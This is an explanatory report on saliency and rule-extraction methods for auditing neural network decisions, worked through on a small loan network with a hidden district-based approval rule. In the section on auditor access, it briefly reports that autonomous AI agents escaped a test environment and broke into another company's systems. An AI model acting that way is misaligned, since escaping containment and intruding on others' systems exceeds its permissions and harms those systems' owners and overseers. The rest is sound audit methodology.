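# Saliency maps and rule extraction as evidence for why a neural network made a decision

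## What an auditor needs to know about a decision

Saliency maps and rule extraction are two families of methods for explaining a neural network's decisions. A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output, while rule extraction restates a network, or one of its decisions, as if-then rules. Neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, are hard to explain because they consist of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted rather than instructions that a programmer wrote. Lenders, hospitals and employers still use them to make decisions about people, and some laws require these users to give reasons. Auditors check those reasons. In this report, an auditor is anyone who examines a model on behalf of others, including evaluators, regulators, court experts and internal reviewers. Their work is difficult because a reason can sound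 right but have little to do with what the network computed.

### How a network reaches a decision

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. A neural network does this with layers of simple arithmetic. The input layer holds the numbers that describe a case. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias, which sets how large the sum must be before the unit responds. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and their units are hidden units. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, write the step for unit i as

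a_i = ReLU( Σ_j w_ij · a_j + b_i )

where the a_j are the incoming numbers, the w_ij the weights and b_i the bias. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0. This small bend matters a great deal. Without it, any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, in which each input counts for the same amount in every case. With it, an input can count for one applicant and not for another.

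The last layer produces a score, and the classifier compares it with a threshold. Training adjusts the network's weights and biases, using many examples with known answers, until most scores fall on the correct side of the threshold. People choose the training procedure and the data but not the individual weights, so nobody can look up the reason for a decision as they would look up a line of code.

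Many explanation methods start from the gradient. For any one input, the slope is the rate at which the score changes when that input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these slopes, and it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. For example, suppose a single unit computes ReLU(3u − 2v). At u = 1 and v = 0, the sum 3u − 2v is 3, so the unit is on and the gradient is (3, −2). At u = 0 and v = 1, the sum is −2, so the unit outputs 0. A slight change in either input leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is (0, 0). But raising u from 0 to 1 would bring the sum to 1 and switch the unit on. An input with a slope of zero can therefore still matter, because the slope only describes the effect of small changes.

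This on-and-off pattern holds for ReLU networks of any size. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, use the known result that such networks are exactly the continuous functions made of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece and can jump at the border between pieces. For a yes/no input, the gradient describes the effect of a slight change in the answer, but no real applicant's answer can fall between yes and no.

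### A loan network with eight possible applicants

A network small enough to check by hand makes all this concrete. It takes three yes/no inputs, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: the applicant has enough income (I), has no debt (D), lives in district A (P). Note that D is 1 when there is *no* debt. The network has two hidden units and one score:

h1 = ReLU(I + D − 1)

h2 = ReLU(P − 2I)

s = h1 + h2 − 0.5

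The network approves the loan if s is above 0. Its weights are hand-picked. The unit h1 is positive only when the applicant has enough income and no debt. The unit h2 is positive for applicants in district A, unless they have enough income, in which case the weight of −2 on income brings it to 0. For example, if an applicant in district A has no debt but not enough income, h1 is ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 and h2 is ReLU(1 − 0) = 1. The score is then 0.5, so the network approves the loan. The three yes/no inputs allow eight kinds of applicant.

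| Applicant (I, D, P) | Enough income | No debt | District A | h1 | h2 | Score s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 001 | no | no | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | approve |
| 010 | no | yes | no | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | approve |
| 100 | yes | no | no | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | refuse |
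| 110 | yes | yes | no | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | approve |
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | approve |

In effect, the network approves "income and no debt, or district A without income". A good audit should uncover the second half of that rule. Applicants of all four kinds without enough income get the loan if they live in district A and are refused if they live elsewhere, whether or not they have debt. A lender would struggle to justify this by credit risk, and it may well be unlawful where district correlates with race or religion.

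The auditor needs to explain the approval of applicant 111, who has enough income, no debt and an address in district A. On paper, this is the least suspicious of the applications. An auditor who starts from it has to find out whether the address affected this approval and whether it affects anyone else's.

### Four questions inside "why?"

"Why did it approve 111?" is really several questions, and a method that answers one of them may be silent on the rest:

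- Did this feature affect the output?
- Which inputs were enough to fix the decision, whatever the others had been?
- What change would have reversed it?
- What general rule does the model follow?

Lawyers and computer scientists have come to much the same list of what an auditor needs to know. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) argues that, to be useful in a legal dispute, an explanation should let an observer tell how far a particular input determined or influenced the output. It might give the main factors in the decision, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the result, or why two similar cases came out differently. Comparing similar cases exposes the loan network most quickly, since 010 and 011 differ only in the district. The paper also notes that suspicion grows when a decision-maker has access to forbidden information or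 to a proxy for it, and an address is a familiar proxy.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) defines the questions exactly for models with yes/no features. A set of features is enough for a decision if every other case that agrees with this one on those features gets the same decision. A smallest such set is called a sufficient reason, or an abductive explanation in the formal literature. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) treats it as the answer to a "Why?" question, because the prediction stays the same as long as the selected values do. A contrastive explanation answers "Why not?" with a smallest set of features that could be changed to flip the decision while the rest stay the same. For the general rule, Ordyniak and colleagues look for combinations of values that guarantee a class, or rule it out, for every possible case.

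Whether a factor was necessary for an outcome and whether it was sufficient are different questions, even in simple cases. Suppose a safe opens only when two keys turn together. Removing either key keeps the safe shut, but neither key can open it alone. Now suppose that either key alone would open the safe, and both are in the lock. Each key is sufficient, so removing one changes nothing. In both cases, nobody can say which key was more important without first defining "important".

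That last problem is serious for the question about influence. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that an explanation method is like a statistic. It summarizes a complicated object in a few numbers, which are useful only if it is clear what question they answer. The paper holds that this is clear for explanations of the form "what would need to change to get a different prediction?" It holds that this is not clear for feature attribution methods, which give every input feature a score for one decision, because different methods give very different scores for the same prediction and so cannot all be measuring the same thing. The paper compares the situation with the p-value, which has a correct interpretation that scientists often miss. Anyone who presents an attribution score therefore needs to say what comparison it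 is based on, though the argument does not show that every such score is meaningless.

An auditor also needs to know which inputs an explanation covers. A local explanation concerns one decision, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines both as simple models that approximate the original. A local explanation has to be accurate within a chosen distance of one input, and a global one over the whole region in which people mean to use the model. If distance is the number of answers that differ, the neighbourhood of 111 at distance 1 contains three other applicants, 011, 101 and 110, only one of whom lacks income. An explanation could be perfect for this neighbourhood without covering the comparison between 010 and 011. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) makes the same point with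 a different loan example, in which income accounts well for one applicant's result but has low relevance across applicants if the outcomes depend on how features interact.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network computed, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned that researchers often conflate the two, which is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there, since the judge has no cue to distrust it. Any loan officer would accept "income and no debt" as grounds for approving 111, which makes the explanation plausible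 but gives the auditor no evidence that it is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. If they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do their jobs without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers that came with sensible-looking highlights, and their performance would improve, even though every highlight misstates what the model relied on.

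Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg traced the tests to three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be wrong. The second is that when a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, it reasons similarly, so the explanations should be similar too. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and each part contributes independently, which justifies deleting the high-scoring parts to see whether the output changes.

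None of these assumptions is safe. The loan network violates independence because what the district contributes depends on income. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with the same input-output behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, one from robust features and the other from brittle shortcuts. Changing the −2 in h2 to −1 gives a mild example, since every row of the table stays the same. But for applicant 111, the sum inside h2 moves from −1 to 0, where ReLU bends, so a method that uses slopes may treat the two networks differently.

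Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, and that it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs. Nobody has yet settled how to measure that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the proxies for it rest on different assumptions and the conclusions drawn from them can vary with the task and the model.

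### What the auditor can look at

What an auditor can learn also depends on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual levels. With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the values of certain hidden units. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, hidden values and gradients, and the freedom to retrain it. A developer can also let auditors run any analysis on its servers without copying the weights, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. Outside-the-box access covers information beyond the model itself, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

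For the loan network, queries alone are enough. Eight of them fill in the decision column, which is all an auditor needs to answer any question about which applicants the network approves. But the number of rows doubles with each yes/no input, and thirty inputs already give more than a billion. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Having the weights does not remove the obstacle either. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) studies networks of nearly the same design, with yes/no inputs, one layer of ReLU units and one output, and proves that deciding whether such a network always outputs 0 is NP-hard. For a loan network, this means deciding whether it refuses every applicant, and no known method does that quickly for every large network.

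How much access helps an auditor depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model these networks could see, how many queries they got and how large they were. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. In the loan network, if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the approval rate is 75% in district A and 25% everywhere else. An auditor can easily find that gap with queries, but the gap alone doesn't show that it comes entirely from applicants without income.

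Another task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the yes/no decision did no better than chance, with any amount of data or computing power. The auditor's AUROC was about 0.50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, seeing the model's raw score added 0.08, and seeing the hidden layers nearest the output and nearest the input added 0.06 and 0.05, respectively. Detection was still far from reliable. Neither task involves explaining a single decision, so the results bear on that only indirectly. They show that an auditor who sees only yes/no answers may be unable to tell whether those answers are genuine.

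The developer usually decides how much an outsider sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third-party access to the most advanced systems often stops at black-box queries. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes access levels tied to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with black-box access for minor updates and low-risk models and grey-box access for releases that are significantly more capable. Access can stay limited even after a serious incident. When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main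 model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

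## How saliency methods score the inputs

Saliency methods measure different things about a decision, so their scores for the same decision often differ. The approval of applicant 111, whose score is 0.5, is a small enough example to check each method by hand. This section lists its saliency scores in the order income, no debt, district A.

### Slopes and averages of slopes

Which inputs would move the score most if they changed slightly? The plain gradient answers this question. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned it into a map for image classifiers. They started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image x₀ a linear function approximates its class score S:

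S(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

The weights w are the gradient. A single backward pass, the layer-by-layer calculation of slopes that training also uses, computes them all. Simonyan and colleagues then took the absolute value of each weight and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" (2013) used gradient maps to locate objects in an image-recognition contest, expecting the highlighted pixels to lie on the object. The network had been trained only on image labels, not on marked object positions. With five guesses per image, it failed on 46.4% of the test images, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on positions. Gradient maps therefore carry information about where objects are. But this is mainly evidence that the maps are plausible, because nobody knew which pixels the network had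 relied on.

For applicant 111, the sum inside h1 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so h1 is on and the score has a slope of 1 for both income and no debt. The sum inside h2 is 1 − 2 = −1, so h2 is off. District A enters the score only through h2, so its slope is 0. The gradient is (1, 1, 0).

Dropping the signs can mislead. For applicant 001, who gets the loan because of the district, the gradient is (−2, 0, 1). A map without signs would show income as the most important input but not that more income would lower the score.

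Gradient maps of photographs also tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the slopes for one pixel as an image changed into another that looks identical to a person. The classification stayed correct throughout, but the slopes swung sharply. They proposed averaging the maps M of n noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ_k M(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²)

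Here N(0, σ²) is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. SmoothGrad thus measures how steep the score is, on average, around an input. Smilkov and colleagues got the best pictures with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

In the loan network, the user's choice of noise level σ determines how much of the district's effect appears in the scores. With many copies, SmoothGrad gives about (0.97, 1.00, 0.01) at σ = 0.2 and about (0.55, 0.92, 0.19) at σ = 0.5. The noise switches h2 on in about 1% of copies at the lower level and 19% at the higher one. Each time, this subtracts 2 from the slope for income and adds 1 to the slope for the district.

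Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object. They acknowledged that the speckles might faithfully describe what the network does. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give this some support. They kept the gradient formula but trained networks to keep their answers when someone alters an image to fool them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the gradient maps became more concentrated. Their Gini index, which is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the total, rose from 0.49 to 0.68, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90.9% to 80.5%. If training alone can change the speckle this much, some of it reflects how the network works, and smoothing may hide it from an auditor.

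Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted to show which parts of an image excite a chosen unit. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at any ReLU that is off. Their version also blocks it wherever the signal is negative:

R_in = R_out, if z > 0 and R_out > 0; otherwise R_in = 0

where z is the sum inside the ReLU, R_out the signal that arrives from the layer above and R_in the signal that continues towards the input. The maps are much sharper, but Springenberg and colleagues noted that they are not true gradients. In the loan network, both hidden units raise the score, so there is no negative signal to block and the result is again (1, 1, 0). Suppose the network had a third unit, ReLU(P), that lowered the score with a weight of −1. The gradient for district A would then be −1, while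 guided backpropagation would still give 0. An auditor looking for evidence that counted against an applicant could miss it entirely. The method also did badly in tests that randomise a network's weights, as Sankaran (2026) recounts in *Saliency Maps*.

### From sensitivity to contribution

An input can have a steep slope and still contribute little. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments that grow over ten years into a capital of

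C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂

Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the slopes, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. But if the investor started with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000, which reverses the ranking.

Gradient times input is the simplest way to turn slopes into contributions:

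score_i = x_i · ∂s/∂x_i

For a linear function, this score is exactly what each input adds. For a network, it is what each input would add if its slope had been the same from zero to its current value. All three inputs of applicant 111 are 1, so the scores are again (1, 1, 0). They add up to 2, but moving from applicant 000 to applicant 111 raises the loan score by only 1, from −0.5 to 0.5. The total is too high because h1 stays off until the sum of income and no debt exceeds 1.

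Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that, as a side effect of the multiplication, an input coded as 0 always scores 0. If black is coded as 0, a map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. The same problem affects applicant 001's scores. Insufficient income keeps h2 on, but gradient times input gives income a score of 0. If the lender had coded insufficient income as 1 instead of 0, the same network would give it a score of 2.

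Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the final score among the units that produced it. It starts at the output and works backwards. Under one common rule, the ε-rule, each unit i receives a share of the relevance R_j of every unit j that it feeds, in proportion to its part of the sum inside j:

R_i = Σ_j [ w_ji · a_i / (Σ_k w_jk · a_k + b_j ± ε) ] · R_j

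The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. For applicant 111, the output's relevance is its score, 0.5. The unit h1 contributes 1 to a sum of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it receives (1 / 0.5) · 0.5 = 1, and h2 receives 0. Income and no debt each contribute 1 to the sum of 1 inside h1, so each receives (1 / 1) · 1 = 1. The input relevances are therefore (1, 1, 0), and the two biases account for the remaining −1.5 of the score.

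Ancona and colleagues showed that this LRP rule always gives the same result as gradient times input when all the hidden units are ReLUs. Other LRP rules give different results, so the name "LRP" alone does not identify the calculation.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues (2016), answers a question about regions: where are the patterns that support this class? It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each feature map A^k a weight, the average slope of the class score over the map's Z cells. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to 0:

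α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij

L_ij = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A^k_ij )

Grad-CAM users normally take the feature maps from a late layer, where the grid is coarse. If the image is 224 by 224 pixels and the grid is 7 by 7, each cell stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Software then enlarges the grid smoothly, which makes the map look more precise than the calculation behind it. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on a small watermark could at best find the right corner of the image. The loan network has no feature maps, so Grad-CAM does not apply to it.

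### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Slopes at the input fail when the function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient gives x no credit for a rise that it caused. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

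IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets the full credit of 1. The method divides the difference between an output and the baseline's output among the inputs, assuming that they all move together at a steady pace. The scores always add up to that difference, a property called completeness.

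The baseline for 111 is the all-zero applicant, 000. At a fraction α of the way from 000 to 111, all three inputs equal α. The sum inside h1 is 2α − 1, so h1 is off for the first half of the line and on for the second. The sum inside h2 is α − 2α = −α, so h2 stays off. The slopes are (0, 0, 0) on the first half and (1, 1, 0) on the second, so they average to (0.5, 0.5, 0). These scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

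A second possible baseline is 011, an applicant who differs from 111 only in income. Along the line from 011 to 111, the sum inside h1 is α, so h1 contributes a slope of 1 for income throughout. The sum inside h2 is 1 − 2α, so h2 contributes a slope of −2 on the first half and 0 on the second. The total slope for income is therefore −1 on the first half and 1 on the second, which averages to a score of 0. The inputs for no debt and district A do not change, so they also score 0. But changing income does affect the loan score, which falls from 0.5 to 0 at the halfway point and then rises back to 0.5. A score of 0 can therefore mean that an input had no effect or that its effects cancelled out.

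A program approximates the integral with a sum over steps along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, and they recommend checking the total every time. This check can reveal arithmetic errors, but not whether the baseline suits the question.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline because it contains no objects. They warn that a near-zero score is not enough to make an input a good baseline. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but if that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the alterations. Loan applications have no equivalent of a black picture, since even applicant 000 is a person who is in debt, lacks enough income and lives outside district A.

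The factor x_i − x′_i also gives a score of 0 to any input that has the same value for the applicant and the baseline. If a lender's baseline is a typical customer who lives in district A, Integrated Gradients will give the district a score of 0 for every other applicant from there, however the network uses addresses. For applicant 111, the district scores 0 with any of the other seven applicants as the baseline, because either the baseline lives in district A and the factor is 0, or h2 stays off along the whole line.

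Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line with axioms, properties that any good method should have. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if their internal structures differ. DeepLIFT, a method that works backwards like LRP but compares each unit's activity with its activity at the baseline, breaks this axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks that always produce the same output. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's basic rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for one network and (2, −1) for the other, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

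Sundararajan and colleagues found that LRP breaks the axiom too, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats both claims. The claim about LRP is too broad, because in a ReLU network the ε-rule with biases gives the same scores as gradient times input, and those scores depend only on the function the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. However, they acknowledged that averaging over several paths gives other methods that meet all their axioms, including Shapley values.

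### Scores from removing inputs

An auditor without access to gradients can remove an input and see what happens. Zeiler and Fergus did this for images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering parts of a picture and watching the classifier's output. For one input at a time, the score is

score_i = s(x) − s(x with x_i set to 0)

For applicant 111, setting "income" to 0 gives applicant 011, whose score is also 0.5. Setting "no debt" to 0 gives 101, whose score is −0.5, and setting "district A" to 0 gives 110, whose score is 0.5. The changes are therefore (0, 1, 0). They show the applicant which single fact, if it were missing, would have lowered the score. Removing only income or only the district makes no difference, because either one is enough as long as the applicant has no debt.

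The result depends on how much the auditor removes at once. Ancona and colleagues covered an image with grey patches of different sizes, and only the larger patches brought out the main subject. In the loan network, removing the income and no-debt inputs together turns applicant 111 into 001, who still gets the loan, even though the separate scores of 0 and 1 for those inputs add up to a fall of 1 in the output.

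LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, tries many removals and fits a simple model to the results. Its question is which weighted sum best imitates the network near this input. Let z be a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs remain, and f(z) the network's output for that combination. LIME finds the weights φ that minimise

Σ_z π(z) · ( f(z) − φ₀ − Σ_i φ_i · z_i )²

usually with a small penalty on large weights. The factor π(z) is larger for combinations closer to the original, so it decides what "near" means. In the loan network, suppose the fit uses all eight combinations equally and no penalty. The weight for each input is then the average score with it minus the average score without it, which gives (0, 0.5, 0.5). If π(z) shrinks so fast that only 111 and its three immediate neighbours count, the weights become (0, 1, 0). The district's importance goes from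 0.5 to 0 through a setting that many readers of the explanation would never see.

Shapley values come from the economics of sharing costs, and Lundberg and Lee popularised them for machine learning under the name SHAP. Imagine starting from the baseline and switching the inputs to their actual values one by one. Each input gets credit for the change in the score at its turn. Because the credit depends on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all n! orders of n inputs:

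φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_orders [ s(after switching i) − s(before switching i) ]

Three inputs have six orders. For applicant 111 and the baseline 000, the credits are as follows.

| Order | Income | No debt | District A |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, P | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| I, P, D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D, I, P | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D, P, I | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P, I, D | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| P, D, I | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

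In the fifth order, for instance, district A raises the score from −0.5 to 0.5, income then lowers it to −0.5, and having no debt raises it to 0.5 again. The district gets half the total credit, which points the auditor to the suspicious part of the rule. Yet income, which feeds both hidden units, gets a value of 0 because its gain in one order cancels its loss in another.

The baseline can also be a whole population. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines completeness for this case as the scores adding up to the output minus the average output over the baseline population. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average loan score is 0, and the Shapley values for 111 are (0, 0.375, 0.125). The district now gets a quarter of the total instead of half. Completeness holds with both baselines, but Bilodeau and colleagues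 proved that it does not make scores a reliable guide to what a model would do if an input changed.

Exact Shapley values take too much computation when a network has many inputs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which can be ordered in 10,000! (factorial) ways. KernelSHAP estimates the values with a weighted fit like LIME's, using weights π(z) that make the values exact if the fit covers every combination of inputs.

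### Scoring the words in a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient methods score every number in the list, and the sum of these scores is the token's score. For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero embedding as the baseline. In a model that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, the method showed that the model treated "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, which is sensible, but also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

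Removal methods need only the model's answers. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, applied them to language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The formulas are the same as for images, with the probability of the chosen answer as the output, but the auditor has to decide how to remove a word. Deleting it keeps the text fairly natural, while replacing it with a placeholder keeps the other words in position but adds a symbol that was absent from many models' training data.

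One of Delaunay's examples is a note about an emergency patient with "sudden facial droop and slurred speech". The model gave a probability of 0.987 that the patient needed immediate care. Removing any one word changed this by less than 0.01, because the remaining signs of a stroke were enough to produce nearly the same result. The five words whose removal changed it most included "glasses", from a remark that the patient wears them for reading. LIME, which removes words in combination, ranked "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" highest. KernelSHAP ranked "slurred" first, but "ambulance" second.

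This gets worse when probabilities are close to 1. In Delaunay's illustration, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds, a measure of evidence with no upper limit, from 4.5 to 2.8, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Running KernelSHAP on log-odds avoids this compression and, for the stroke note, ranked the same three words highest as LIME did.

The fitted sum can also imitate the model poorly, so its fit is worth checking. On a set of yes/no questions about whether one sentence follows from another, Delaunay found that the typical fit accounted for only 2.8% of the variation in probability across the combinations of words, and 33.3% of the variation in log-odds. Word scores from a fit that poor are weak evidence of how the model combines the words.

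Models that write free text have no single probability to track. TokenSHAP, which Delaunay describes, instead hides parts of the prompt and measures how similar the new response is to the original. Its scores therefore show which words affected the response as a whole, which may not be the decision the auditor cares about.

### Why the methods disagree

The results for applicant 111 look contradictory only without the questions.

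| Method | Question | Scores (I, D, P) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the score rise when one input moves slightly? | (1, 1, 0) |
| Removing one input | How far does the score fall when this input alone becomes 0? | (0, 1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients from 000 | How does the rise from 000 divide if all inputs move together? | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients from 011 | How does the difference from 011 divide if all inputs move together? | (0, 0, 0) |
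| Shapley values from 000 | How does the rise from 000 divide, on average, if inputs switch one at a time? | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |

Every row is correct, so a lender could defend the network with Integrated Gradients, which gives the district no weight, and a critic could attack it with Shapley values, which give the district half the credit. Before they could settle their dispute, they would have to agree on which question they are asking and, for the last three rows, which baseline to use.

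Some disagreement would remain even then, because a single number per input cannot describe how inputs work together. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for the methods they compared, the scores of every group of inputs add up to the effect of removing that group only if the model behaves linearly. They measured how closely the sums tracked the effects, using 100 random groups of inputs for each example and about a thousand examples from each dataset. In a simple, nearly linear network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and the sums matched the effects almost perfectly. In Inception V3, a large image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor even at identifying whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

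In one test on a network that reads handwritten digits, pixels were ranked in two ways: by the effect of removing each one alone, and by Integrated Gradients. Deleting the top pixels from the first ranking lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, deleting those from the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. Pixels that matter only as a group score low when removed one at a time, so neither ranking is best for every purpose.

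Taimeskhanov and Garreau explain why the methods still often give similar scores. They prove that any method that is complete and linear, and gives 0 to inputs with no effect, stays close to gradient times input when the model's slopes change slowly. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of models are the sums of its scores for each model. Agreement between such methods is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since their shared axioms already make their scores similar. The guarantee is also of little use at the bends of a ReLU network, where slopes jump.

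A change to a network can alter the results of one saliency method but not another. Replacing h1 in the loan network with ReLU(2I + D − 2) leaves all eight applicants' scores and decisions the same, so single removal and Shapley values do not change. But the new unit switches on two-thirds of the way from 000 to 111, and Integrated Gradients changes from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.67, 0.33, 0). The difference comes entirely from points along the line where an applicant would have, say, 0.7 of a "yes" for income.

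Removal methods avoid these fractional answers, but with more inputs they also create combinations that no real person could have. For example, switching age and work history separately can produce a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such combinations distort Shapley values, because a network's response to cases unlike any in its training data may be largely unrelated to how it treats real ones.

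## How rules are extracted from a trained network

An if-then rule can state that enough income helps a loan applicant only if they also have no debt, which a saliency score cannot express. Researchers have extracted such rules from trained networks since 1988. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers that propose extraction methods, most of which are suited to networks with few layers.

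Rule extraction methods are usually classified by how much they use the network's internal workings. Decompositional methods derive rules for each hidden and output unit, then combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. Eclectic methods examine the hidden units but produce rules that lead directly from inputs to outputs. The boundaries between these categories are loose. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) calls a classic method that derives rules from the network's weights eclectic, whereas *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) counts the same line of work as decompositional. Auditors will find it more useful to know what access each method requires.

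| Route | What the auditor needs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | Every weight and bias | If-then or "at least M of these N" rules for each unit |
| Querying the network | Answers to chosen inputs, plus sample data | A decision tree |
| Learning rules over hidden units | Hidden values and outputs for a sample of inputs | If-then rules with thresholds |
| Recovering an automaton | Answers to chosen sequences and, usually, the network's internal state after each step | States and the transitions between them |

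### Reading the weights

This method treats every hidden unit as either on or off, then looks for the combinations of inputs that switch each unit on.

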